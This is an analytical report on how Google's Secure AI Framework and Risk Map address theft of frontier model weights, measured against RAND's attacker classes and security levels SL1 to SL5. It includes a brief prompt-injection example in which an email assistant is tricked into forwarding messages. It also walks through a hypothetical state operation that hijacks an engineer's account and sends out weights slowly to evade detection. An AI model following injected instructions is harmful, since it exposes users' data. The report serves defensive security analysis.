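# Google's Secure AI Framework and Google DeepMind's position on protecting model weights

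## What model weights are and how attackers who want them are ranked

Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), first published in June 2023, is guidance for organisations that build and run AI systems. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, has separately stated how well developers should protect the weights of their most capable models. Weights are the learned numbers that hold a trained model's abilities, and anyone who copies them can run and alter the model. The hardest attackers to stop are state attackers, meaning government hacking or intelligence services and groups working for them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues published by the American research organisation RAND, is the usual reference on how hard they are to stop.

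Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. The weights of a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models existing when its developer builds it, take up terabytes of storage. RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens (word fragments) with a trained model. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs computers to run it on and the model's architecture, the layout into which the weights fit, though the weights themselves may reveal the architecture.

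A company that sells access to a model keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers send text in and get text back, and the company can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. These controls are not part of the weights, so a copy on someone else's hardware runs without them. The copy does keep any refusals the developer trained into the model, but they are not much of an obstacle. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that an adversary with the weights can run the model and fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples) without doing any research of its own. The owner cannot recall a stolen copy, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that the thief could pass an unconstrained version on to others at scale.

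Stealing a frontier model saves a state time, and *AI Security Priorities* says the victim's country could lose years of technological advantage. The model may also be directly useful to an intelligence service. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that AI as of April 2026 made hacking skills much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. In an interview about RAND's 2023 interim report for VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Nevo thought it plausible that models would matter a good deal to national security within two years.

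Whether a state has already stolen such a model is unknown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its day leaked permanently (a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024), but these were leaks rather than intelligence operations. The lack of publicly confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has occurred, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed mentioned that the vast majority of top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public.

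### Three problems under one name

"AI security" can mean at least three things, and guidance that is thorough on one may barely touch another.

Application security protects software in use from hostile inputs, data leaks and abuse. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. If an email assistant follows a hidden instruction to forward the last ten messages to a stranger, the attacker gets the messages but not the model's weights.

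Weight theft, or exfiltration, means taking the weights file itself out of the owner's systems. For example, a foreign intelligence service might bribe an engineer to copy the weights from a research server with weaker controls than the main storage system. That engineer would be an insider, someone with legitimate access who steals or helps a thief.

Distillation means training a new model on another model's answers. It copies abilities without taking the weights, but the copier gets only an imitation and still has to pay to train it. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA warned that six China-based AI firms had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

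Some defences help against more than one kind of attack. Timely software updates, strong authentication and access logs protect both customer data and weights. A sandbox, which confines any code that a model runs, limits the damage from a prompt injection and also blocks one way of reaching the weights. Caps on the number of queries per account slow distillation and catch some ordinary abuse. But a filter that detects hidden instructions won't stop a bribed engineer. Distillation also works when the weights are kept in an isolated store, because the copier collects the answers that the company sells to its customers.

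The categories of attack overlap somewhat. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in an OpenAI service that let researchers at the firm Xint move reasoning traces, a model's working notes, from one model to another. The flaw is an application bug, but its likely use is cheaper distillation. Nevo and colleagues included distillation in their study but excluded prompt injection, except where it makes a system run the attacker's code.

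### How RAND ranked the attackers

The study is based mainly on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. RAND thanks, among others, Phil Venables, who led security at Google Cloud, and Vijay Bolina, who led it at Google DeepMind, but adds that not every expert supports every conclusion.

The researchers used the interviews and published cases to identify 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get at weights, which they sorted into nine groups. The vectors range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, tampered supplies and armed break-ins. The researchers included a vector if it had worked in the real world, if several experts vouched for secret cases, or if most experts who commented thought it was new but likely.

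The researchers then sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each class covers operations roughly comparable to, or weaker than, a team of a stated size and means.

| Class | People and time | Budget for one operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
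| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; also insiders with far less money but real access | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people skilled in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations, a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first |

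States therefore fall into two classes of attacker, OC4 and OC5. OC5 operations are rare, but Nevo and colleagues estimate that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so an AI company could attract one without being a top national priority.

Experts scored the feasibility of every attack vector for every class of attacker from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming the victim was an average technology company with only basic defences. Tricking staff into giving up access scored 3 even for amateurs and 5 from OC3 upward. Bribery scored 1 for OC2 and 4 for OC3. Placing a spy as a job candidate scored 1 for every class below the states, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. According to the summary, about a dozen vectors are feasible for states but probably not for anyone else. A stricter reading of the scores in a later chapter gives eight.

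Distillation scored only 2 for OC3 and OC4, and 3 for OC5. That looks low beside the American agencies' 2026 warning, but the scores measured progress towards stealing the weights, and a good imitation of a model falls short of that. The experts agreed that their estimates for AI-specific attacks were very uncertain.

Hacking skill has also become cheaper since 2024. If AI agents let novices hack, as Sperisen and colleagues found, a person with $1,000 may no longer be an OC1 attacker. The scale still works because it compares operations with human teams of a given strength, but the labels in its last column become less reliable.

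### The five security levels

Each class of attacker has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which describes a system that can stop attackers of that class. Each level includes the defences of the levels below it. RAND generally assigned the defence against each attack vector to the lowest level whose attackers had scored above 1 on that vector, then adjusted the assignments with its experts.

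A company reaches SL1 by using modern commercial products sensibly, with measures such as multifactor authentication, access logs and basic staff training. SL2 requires the company to apply basic security measures everywhere. It stores weights only on servers, never on laptops, and transfers them only over encrypted channels. Outside reviewers test its defences. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

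At SL3, the company gathers all copies of the weights into a central, restricted store, and authorised staff work with them only through software that makes copying hard. Sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The company also runs an insider-threat programme, has an elite outside team test the system by attacking it, and protects the weights with two independent layers of security.

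SL4 is meant to withstand a state's routine operations. At this level, software assurances are no longer enough for critical points, which must be protected by hardware. Confidential computing protects the weights even while the model is running. The company tests its employees' integrity and vets its investors, and the number of security layers rises from two to four. Hardware also limits how fast data can leave. Transferring one terabyte takes a little over two hours at one gigabit a second, but about three months at one megabit a second, which gives defenders time to notice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) later built on this idea, proposing a scheme for moving from SL3 to SL4 by extending the time needed for a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

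SL5 asks for eight independent security layers, a completely isolated network for weights outside production use, extremely reliable suppliers, and protection equal to what the US government requires for top secret compartmented information. RAND says systems at the lower levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, but is more cautious about SL5, saying only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed to". The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes how this might be built. The weights would be kept in enclaves, each confined to a single facility, inside a network with no outside connection. Bandwidth at the boundary would be physically limited in case every other measure fails.

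The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people could have access, with some insisting that weights are secure only if that number is in the low tens. A claim to have reached SL3 therefore has a fairly settled meaning, much more so than a claim to have reached SL4.

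### What was possible soon, and what was not

Nevo and colleagues listed measures that frontier companies had not yet fully put in place and could mostly complete within about a year. They recommended that companies centralise the copies of the weights, cut the number of people with access, harden the interfaces, start insider-threat programmes, add layers of defence and hire outside attackers to test the defences. The list also included confidential computing, the hardest of the measures.

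In 2024 nobody could protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable states, and the researchers thought the necessary measures might take around five years to develop and deploy. RAND judged SL5 impossible at the time and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concluded that some improvements could come fairly quickly, but that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would likely take years.

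Two and a half years later, the leading companies seem to have roughly the level of security that the quick measures would provide. The *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3. OpenAI has reportedly been hiring from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

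### Four tests

RAND's distinctions suggest four questions to put to any document about AI security, Google's included.

1. Does it name the weights as the asset? Advice to "protect the AI system" may mean only the application, and most defences against prompt injection leave the file unguarded.

2. Does it name state attackers? A passing mention is not enough. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes it, covers state-sponsored programmes only where they use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques". That leaves out the operations a frontier developer has most reason to fear.

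3. Does it set a level of protection? A list of good practices gives no idea of which thief they would stop. RAND's levels are one way to supply that, and Google DeepMind later adopted them for its recommendations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* asks for more, and faults Anthropic for offering a vague estimate of resources where it wanted a numerical threshold.

4. Can outsiders check compliance? RAND describes its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so naming a level certifies nothing. An outsider would need published results or an independent auditor with access. For OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026, the public had two unnamed people talking to a newspaper.

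## What the 2023 Secure AI Framework says about stealing a model

Two of Google's security executives, Royal Hansen and Phil Venables, wrote the blog post that launched SAIF on 8 June 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google releases Secure AI Framework to help companies protect AI models* (2023). Hansen led information security strategy for Google's technical infrastructure, according to the podcast page for Snyk's *SAIF effective risk management and AI security standards with Royal Hansen*. Venables led security at Google Cloud, which rents computing power and software to other organisations.

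In the post, Google called SAIF a "conceptual framework" and argued that the industry needed clear security standards for building and deploying AI. The aim was for deployed models to be "secure-by-default". Google also published a short summary and an eleven-page implementation guide, both for public and private organisations of every kind. In an interview for Axios' *Google lays out its vision for securing AI* (2023), Venables said that basic controls could manage many of the risks of AI and that mature organisations already used many of these practices elsewhere in their business.

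Hansen and Venables listed four AI-specific risks that SAIF should help to mitigate. The first is "stealing the model", followed by poisoning the training data, prompt injection and extracting confidential information from the training data. They did not explain what they meant by stealing or mention it again in the post. Reporters covering the launch did not take the phrase to mean stealing weights. Axios wrote of hackers who manipulate models or steal training data, and SiliconANGLE of attempts to steal a neural network's code and training dataset.

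The following month, Fabian and Crisp (2023) repeated the four risks in *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI*, a Google report on how the company's hackers test its AI, and linked each risk to a source. Judging by the order of the links, the source for stealing the model is *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* by Wallace, Stern and Song (2020). The researchers sent millions of sentences to translation services run by Google, Bing and Systran, then trained their own models on the translations. On a standard English-to-German test, Google's system scored 32.0 for similarity to human translations and the imitation scored 31.5. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the data for such a copy could cost as little as $10.

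That experiment was distillation rather than exfiltration, because no weights left anyone's servers. Elsewhere in their report, Fabian and Crisp described a thief who copies the model file itself. Google therefore seems to have counted both as model theft, so it is hard to tell from the launch post alone how much of SAIF was about weights.

### The six core elements

The first of SAIF's six elements is to extend an organisation's existing security foundations to AI. Organisations should review the controls they already have, work out which ones apply to AI and fill the gaps. Google's summary gives the example of SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Companies stop it by cleaning and limiting what users enter, and Google suggests adapting that defence to protect running AI applications from prompt injection.

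Google's implementation guide, *Secure AI Framework Approach*, gives another example under the same element that does concern weights. An organisation can encrypt its data and give the keys only to certain roles, and Google adds that encryption may also be needed to keep AI models from being stolen or tampered with. This advice is sound but basic, as RAND puts encryption of weights at SL1 and a proper system for managing the keys at SL2. A thief can't use an encrypted file without the key, but servers normally have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and anyone whose role comes with a key can decrypt them too. The first element therefore protects both the application and the weights, but does little against an insider.

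The second element covers detection and response. Google tells organisations to monitor the inputs and outputs of their generative AI systems, look for anomalies, and use threat intelligence (research on what attackers are doing) to anticipate attacks. Most of the guide's advice here is about output. For example, organisations should prepare to enforce content policies against hate speech and violent images.

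These measures protect the running application. They might also expose someone who is distilling the model, because distillation takes a great many queries. But monitoring the application's inputs and outputs won't reveal an intruder copying weights from a storage server, because the copying doesn't pass through the application. Threat intelligence could help if it covered the groups most likely to want the weights, but Google does not say whose activity organisations should follow.

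The third element, automating defences, means using AI to respond to attacks faster while people still make the important decisions. In the guide's example, an AI system quickly reviews a malware file that an analyst would need a long time to take apart. The analyst can then ask the system for a YARA rule, a pattern that finds similar files elsewhere. This helps protect weights as well as applications, since an intruder may use malware to reach either. The benefit to weights is incidental, though, because the threats Google wants AI to detect are data breaches, malicious content and AI bias. Google also mentions "model protection" as a newer kind of security technology, but does not explain what it is.

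The fourth element is for organisations to apply the same controls across all their platforms and tools. Google says it does this by extending its default protections to Vertex AI, its platform for building and running models, and to Security AI Workbench, a set of AI tools for security teams. It also points to Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, as a tool that a whole organisation can share.

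Consistent controls protect both applications and weights, and they are probably the framework's second most useful element for protecting weights, after encryption. A thief needs only one copy, and RAND recommends keeping the number of copies small and warns that a less secure copy can undo otherwise comprehensive security. Google, however, recommends consistency mainly because overlapping frameworks add cost and complexity, and it advises organisations to limit how many frameworks they use.

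The fifth element is constant testing. Organisations should have red teams (ethical hackers who attack a system to find its weaknesses) test their AI products, and should keep up with new attacks such as prompt injection and data poisoning. If a red team finds a way to misuse an AI system, Google wants the organisation to fix the flaw and use the finding to improve its defences generally. The summary also suggests fine-tuning models to respond better to attacks. All this protects the running application. A red team could also try to steal the weights, and RAND's SL3 includes red-teaming that pays attention to them, but Google does not suggest testing for weight theft in the guide.

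The last element is to assess AI risks in the context of the business. Google asks for an inventory of models, a risk profile for each, and checks on where data came from and whether the model performs as it should. These measures mostly protect the application, although a security team could at least use the inventory to see which models it has to guard.

The guide's example of how to rank risks is a poor fit for weight theft. Google writes that AI systems that affect people's lives, such as those in healthcare or finance, will probably need heavier security than systems for marketing or customer service. This ranking suits the risk of a bad decision about a patient or a borrower. But it would place a frontier model that answers customer service queries low, even though the model's weights might be the company's most valuable asset.

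### The guide's imagined reader

The implementation guide has four steps. An organisation works out what business problem AI will solve, assembles a team, gives everyone a grounding in AI, and then applies the six elements. Google introduces the first step by saying that many organisations "are considering using AI for the first time" or expanding what they have. The models in its examples summarise analysts' reports, detect fraud, assess credit risk and trade stocks. For the third step, Google links to a glossary for business executives.

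The suggested team includes nine groups, among them business owners, lawyers, data scientists and cloud engineers. No group on the list is specifically assigned to vet staff or catch spies, though the security team might do it.

Google clearly did not write the guide for companies that train frontier models, but the guide does not exclude them. Google notes that training a model has different security implications from buying one. It also makes developers responsible for "implementing security controls to protect AI systems from attack", but does not specify how strong those controls should be.

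### How often the guide mentions theft, insiders and states

The table below gives the results of a word search through the headings and body text of Google's guide, *Secure AI Framework Approach* (2023), counting every form of each word. The search used a reposted copy because text extracted from Google's PDF is missing some letter pairs, including the "ft" in "theft".

| Subject | Words searched for | Occurrences |
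|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model | theft, steal, stolen, exfiltration, weights | 1 ("stolen") |
| Insiders | insider | 0 |
| State attackers | nation-state, espionage, government | 1 ("governments", as partners) |
| Bias, for comparison | bias, biased, biases | 6 |

Google mentions theft only once in the guide, in its advice about encryption. It also mentions governments only once, in the conclusion, where it hopes for their support. The only adversaries in the guide are unspecified "malicious actors", who appear in the explanation of red teaming.

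The guide refers to unauthorised access twice, and its advice to give encryption keys only to certain roles limits what a dishonest employee can take. But it doesn't mention bribery, infiltration, coercion or stolen credentials in any wording, and RAND rated several of these as quite feasible even for criminals.

### SAIF against the four tests

SAIF at best only partly identifies the weights as the asset to protect. The launch post refers to "the model" and the guide to "AI models", and either could mean the weights, but Google never uses the word "weights". The summary, which many readers would have read instead of the guide, does not mention theft.

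SAIF does not specifically address state attackers. In the summary, Google expects adversaries to use AI to scale up their attacks, but does not say who they are. In the launch post, Google promises insights from Mandiant and the Threat Analysis Group, two of its teams that study attackers, but again names no kind of attacker.

SAIF also does not set a level of protection. Google tells organisations to match their security to their own tolerance for risk. According to RAND, general security frameworks tend to do this because it lets organisations tailor their defences, and it is reasonable when an organisation is mainly responsible for its own economic well-being. But different organisations can then reach very different ideas of what good security is. RAND considers that a problem when a breach would harm society at large, as the theft of a frontier model might.

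An organisation can follow SAIF without meeting any threshold or publishing any result, so outsiders have nothing to check. Google promised to support outside standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, which it described as the industry's first AI certification standard. That standard covers how an organisation manages AI, so outsiders could not learn from a certificate which thieves the organisation could stop.

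Google still lists the same six elements on its SAIF page, where it describes SAIF as reflecting its approach to building "ML and generative-AI powered apps". In the introduction to a paper on SAIF for security practitioners, headed "Securing enterprise AI", Google (2025) gives data poisoning, model evasion, prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive data as examples of vulnerabilities.

### The best case for SAIF

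It would be unfair to judge SAIF only as a plan for stopping spies, because most organisations that use AI have no frontier weights to lose. A hospital that buys access to a chatbot should worry about patient data and bad advice, and Google's guide is a reasonable place to start. Venables's emphasis on the basics also has good support. RAND found "overwhelming agreement" among its experts on only two points, one of them the importance of modern, well-implemented security foundations. Without these, a security team cannot properly control its systems, add stronger measures or respond to a breach.

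Google's own infrastructure is a strong example of such foundations. Google Cloud's *Google Infrastructure Security Design Overview* (2023), dated the same month as SAIF, describes data centres with biometric checks, metal detectors and laser-based intrusion detection. Google encrypts user data before storing it, requires employees to log in with phishing-resistant security keys, and limits and monitors what administrators can do. Engineers also need a colleague's approval for certain sensitive actions. RAND asks for approval by more than one person only from SL3 upward.

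If these controls cover the servers that hold Google's models, they make several routes to the weights harder to use, including some that an insider would take. But Google Cloud never mentions AI models in the overview, so readers cannot tell which controls apply to weights. SAIF also does not require other organisations to match these controls. Customers that store their models with Google get some of the benefit, and Google Cloud sells consulting on risks that include "model exfiltration".

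Google was also early to mention model theft, which SAIF did in June 2023, almost a year before RAND's full study. In October 2023, according to VentureBeat, OpenAI wrote that it was investing in safeguards against insiders to protect its unreleased weights. OpenAI's statement was more specific than SAIF because it mentioned both weights and insiders.

Google's red-teaming report, published within weeks, was more specific. In one scenario, Fabian and Crisp imagine a business competitor who sends a phishing message to an engineer and gets into the company's network. The competitor then works through the network to another engineer with access to the model, and copies the model to an outside server. Fabian and Crisp warn that such attacks are already happening, and link to a news story about the leak of Meta's LLaMA model. They also write that Google's red team simulates attackers "ranging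 from nation states" to criminals and malicious insiders. So Google's security staff were thinking about states and insiders in the summer of 2023, even though neither appears in the implementation guide.

In October 2023, Google began to offer rewards for some attacks on its models. Its criteria for reporting bugs in AI products, published on 26 October, include a category called "Model Theft / Exfiltration" (Google, 2023). A researcher can earn a reward for extracting the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model, but not for making an approximate copy, which rules out ordinary distillation. The category is clearer about weights than anything in SAIF. RAND lists bug bounties among the measures for SL2. They are useful for finding flaws that an outsider could exploit, but they don't help against an employee who already has access.

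### What a developer facing a state would still lack

These gaps matter more than they would if only banks and hospitals used SAIF, because Google DeepMind later relied on it in the Frontier Safety Framework, its protocols for severe risks from its most capable models.

A frontier developer that followed the SAIF guide carefully would end up with encrypted models, consistent controls, an inventory and a red team. Following the guide would not lead it to adopt RAND's SL3 measures, such as keeping the weights in a single restricted store, and even those measures are probably not enough to protect against a state.

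RAND's SL4 also calls for measures that few ordinary businesses would consider. A developer at this level bans electronic devices near the machines that store the weights and shields those machines from eavesdropping, including simple methods of reading the signals the machines give off. It audits the source code of the hardware it uses. Its security staff have experience of dealing with intelligence agencies, can find unknown software flaws themselves, and regularly try to steal the company's own weights. They also have the authority to refuse when colleagues want to weaken security for the sake of other goals.

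That authority matters because measures at this level slow people down. RAND expected SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience much more than the lower levels, and found that its experts disagreed most about the most burdensome measures. SAIF offers little help with that trade-off. In the guide, Google promises less toil and faster defences, and advises organisations to avoid needless complexity. This is good advice for a company adopting its first chatbot, but it does not prepare a developer to make its researchers' work more difficult to keep the weights from a foreign intelligence service.

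A developer also cannot make up for these gaps by doing more of what SAIF does recommend. RAND treats the kinds of attack as largely independent routes to the weights, so stronger defenses against one kind do not protect against another.

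## How the SAIF Risk Map handles model theft

Google wrote about model theft in more detail after the 2023 guide. *SAIF Risk Assessment*, by Adkins and Venables, announced a SAIF website in 2024 with a questionnaire that gives organisations a checklist of AI risks. The site also has the SAIF Risk Map, a diagram of how an organisation builds and runs an AI system and what can go wrong at each point. Google uses the word "weights" on the site, gives model theft its own entry and names insiders as possible thieves. None of the risk entries mentions states.

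### How the map works

Google's *SAIF risk map components* divides AI development into four areas with twelve components. The data area covers the sources of training data, how that data is filtered, and the final training set. The infrastructure area covers code, the training process, data and model storage, and the systems that run a model for users. The model area covers the model and the filters on its inputs and outputs. The application area covers the product people use and any agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks for a user.

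Google describes a model as a pairing of code and weights, and warns that attackers could steal weights from storage. It distinguishes two kinds of storage. During training, the system saves checkpoints (snapshots of the unfinished model) and later overwrites them. After training, the developer uploads the finished model to a central repository. An organisation that guards only the repository is still vulnerable, because a checkpoint from late in training is probably almost as valuable as the finished model.

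The map covers 15 risks, including prompt injection, data poisoning and leaks of personal data. Google assigns each one to "model creators", who train models, to "model consumers", who build products with them, or to both. A company that does both, like Google, has both sets of duties.

Google's *SAIF Risk Map*, a guided tour, shows where each risk enters a system, where people may notice it and where an organisation can reduce it. For model theft, Google points to the storage and serving systems and recommends hardening both. Google's *Controls* lists 24 controls, 16 of which apply to particular risks. The other eight, including red teaming, threat detection, incident response and staff education, apply to every risk.

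### The entry on model exfiltration

Google's *Why SAIF?* lists model exfiltration first among the AI-specific risks, as the 2023 launch post did with "stealing the model". The full entry in Google's *Risks* defines it as "unauthorized appropriation of an AI model" to replicate what the model does or to extract intellectual property. Google compares this to stealing code and says it also affects security and privacy.

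Google describes three ways a model can be stolen. An attacker can hack into a cloud environment and take it. Insiders, or outsiders who have taken over privileged insider accounts, can steal models and weights from the systems used for development, deployment or production. If a model runs on a phone or another device, an attacker who has the device may be able to extract the model. A state could realistically use a hijacked insider account, a route the 2023 guide did not mention.

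The Risk Map's real-world example of model theft is the leak of Meta's Llama model, which bypassed Meta's process for reviewing licence applications. That leak had little in common with an intelligence service stealing weights from secure storage.

Google also writes that the size of a model, once saved as a file, is "fairly modest and not a major obstacle" to a thief. That is true of small models, since one with seven billion weights at two bytes each takes up only 14 gigabytes. But frontier models take up terabytes, and RAND treats their size as an advantage for the defender because it makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. Size helps only if the owner limits how much data can leave, because a thief with a fast, unrestricted connection can still copy a large model. Google does not include such a limit among its controls.

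The entry lists three controls, which apply to model creators and to any model consumers that store models themselves:

- Model and data inventory management means tracking all the models, data and code that go into an AI application. An organisation can then find copies of the weights that it had forgotten about.
- Model and data access control means minimising internal access to models and weights, both in storage and in use. Fewer employees can then steal the weights, and fewer accounts are worth hijacking.
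- Secure-by-default tooling means using software and hardware that protect the confidentiality and integrity of AI systems without special configuration. This leaves an attacker fewer flaws to exploit.

All three controls are sensible, and RAND recommends versions of each. But Google describes each control in one sentence and sets no measurable target, so "minimize internal access" could mean 20 people or 2,000.

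In *SAIF in the real world*, Google Cloud security advisers Chuvakin and Stone give slightly more detail. They tell organisations to limit access to raw models and weights where they train the model, require multifactor authentication for access to a deployed model, and log its use and look for anomalies. They also suggest asking how the organisation will protect a model from theft during development, but do not answer the question.

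### The questionnaire

Google's *Risk Self Assessment* has 13 questions, and the answers produce a report showing which risks are relevant to the organisation and which it has already mitigated. Google links three of the questions to model exfiltration. They ask whether the organisation has a complete inventory of its models, whether it has "robust access controls" to minimise, detect and prevent unauthorised reading or copying, and whether it checks its software and hardware for vulnerabilities.

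The question about access controls is better than the control it refers to, because it covers detection and mentions copying. However, Google does not define "robust". A start-up with decent passwords and a laboratory with SL3 security could both honestly answer yes, and both would presumably see model exfiltration listed as a mitigated risk. Google offers the tool for information only and does not collect the answers, so outsiders learn nothing from it about how well anyone protects their weights.

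The questionnaire's report adds a fourth control for exfiltration, integrity management, which means ensuring that nobody can alter data, models or code undetected. Google's main list does not link this control to exfiltration. Integrity management alone would not reveal a theft, since copying a file leaves the original unchanged.

### Imitating or altering a model instead of taking it

Google treats distillation as a separate risk from exfiltration and calls it model reverse engineering. The 2023 launch post was ambiguous, since "stealing the model" seems to have covered both. Google's example is Alpaca 7B, which Stanford researchers made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA 7B on 52,000 examples of a model following instructions. The only specific control for this risk is application access management, which includes limits on how often each user can query the model.

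Google assigns responsibility for the reverse engineering risk only to model consumers, which is odd. The company running the application can set query limits, but the company that trained the model loses out if someone copies its abilities. The distinction matters less for Google itself, because it often both trains the model and runs the application.

The Risk Map also has two entries on tampering. Model source tampering means altering a model's code, its weights or the outside software it depends on. In Google's example, attackers inserted a malicious component into a test version of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models. Model deployment tampering means altering the systems that put a model into service. For example, researchers found that a malicious model on the Hugging Face platform could tamper with any other model there because of the way they shared infrastructure.

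Tampering changes how the owner's model behaves, while theft copies the model without changing the original. A state might do both, because altering the software that handles the weights is one way to extract them. Google maps integrity management to source tampering, so it offers some protection against this kind of theft, even though the exfiltration entry does not include it.

### A state service hijacks an engineer's account

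Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants a frontier model's weights, which take up one terabyte. It has chosen an engineer at the company and plans to use that engineer's account so that its activity looks like ordinary work.

The service first has to take over the account, perhaps with a fake login page. Among Google's general controls, staff education might help the engineer recognise the trick, and threat detection might flag a login from an unusual place. Chuvakin and Stone's advice on multifactor authentication would also help, though some forms are easier to get around than others. RAND requires physical security keys from SL2 upward, with a fresh check for each sensitive action or after a short gap, such as 60 seconds.

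A security key stops someone who has only a stolen password. It is less useful against an attacker who has put malicious software on an engineer's computer and waits for the engineer to log in. At SL3, the company therefore assumes that some attackers already have an insider's access, and gives an outside red team employee credentials to see how far it can get. SL4 adds continuous checks for signs of intrusion on every device with access, and limits what those devices can do.

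Next, the service looks for the weights. If the engineer has no reason to use them, Google's access control could block the attempt, and the service would have to hijack someone else's account. The inventory could also help if it has led the company to delete a forgotten copy on a research server. But if the engineer does work with the weights, the account already has permission to use them, so this kind of access control won't stop the spy.

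SL3 deals with that problem by preventing even authorised users from reading the weights directly. The engineer uses software that runs the model and returns results, or works on an isolated network in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 use the isolated network and 20 make copies. The software needs careful design, because someone could copy the whole model by repeatedly running a function that returns a single weight.

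At SL4, a company would isolate the weights further by keeping them on physically separate machines. Every connection to the outside would pass through specialised hardware that can handle only simple requests, such as running the model. Confidential computing would keep the decryption key inside a protected part of the chip, which runs only audited code and returns only the model's answers. An attacker who hijacked an account would then have no command that outputs the weights. RAND warned in 2024 that the confidential computing available for AI chips did not yet protect against physical attacks.

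The service may now try to order a full copy or change the software that guards the weights. Google's secure tooling might leave it fewer flaws to exploit, and integrity management might reveal an unauthorised change. As Google words them, neither control requires a second person to approve what the engineer's account does. At SL3, at least two people must approve a change to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve a full copy. SL4 adds a waiting period, for example 24 hours, before a change to the software that guards the weights can take effect. A spy who controls several accounts therefore can't propose a change, approve it and put it into effect overnight while the real employees are asleep.

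If all this fails, the service can read the weights and starts sending them out. Threat detection is the main SAIF control that still applies, and a patient thief tries to evade it by sending the weights too slowly to trigger an alert. Google Cloud offers customers tools to prevent data from leaving their systems, but none of SAIF's 24 controls includes a cap on the total amount that leaves.

SL3 has better detection, including checks that add up a user's activity across many small sessions. The company can also leave a fake copy of the weights where only an intruder would open it, though many experts think such traps are ineffective. More importantly, SL3 limits how much data users can send out if they can run their own code on the weights. RAND gives the example of one gigabyte a month for each researcher. At that rate, a single hijacked account would need more than 80 years to send out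 one terabyte.

The limit is weaker than that figure suggests. RAND's example allows up to 50 accounts, and a thief who controlled them all could copy the whole file in 20 months. A thief may also need only part of it. Models still work decently with only four bits per weight, and part of a model may be dangerous on its own, so RAND advises companies to assume that the useful portion is at least ten times smaller than the file. At a tenth of the size, the theft would take about eight years with one account and two months with 50. RAND's other example for SL3 is much stricter. It caps total output at 1% of the weights' size per year, so stealing even the smaller portion would take ten years.

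At SL4, the limit covers every continuous connection to the protected machines, and hardware enforces it, such as cables with limited capacity. RAND suggests a total limit of about 5% of the weights a year. That is looser than 1%, and a thief who needed only a tenth as much data as the full file could take it in two years. But a spy with an engineer's account can't reconfigure the cables, and the limit works even if nobody notices the theft.

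RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits are practical. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The second group's objection is valid when a model serves many customers. A 5% cap on a one-terabyte model allows 50 gigabytes a year, which a million customers would use up if each received about 8,000 words. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* acknowledges that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output it has to send, and calls for other controls where it is not.

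Google's controls are therefore relevant to most of this intrusion, but they depend heavily on the company noticing it. RAND's higher security levels are designed to slow or block the spy even when the company mistakes the spy's activity for the engineer's normal work.

### SAIF 2.0 and agents

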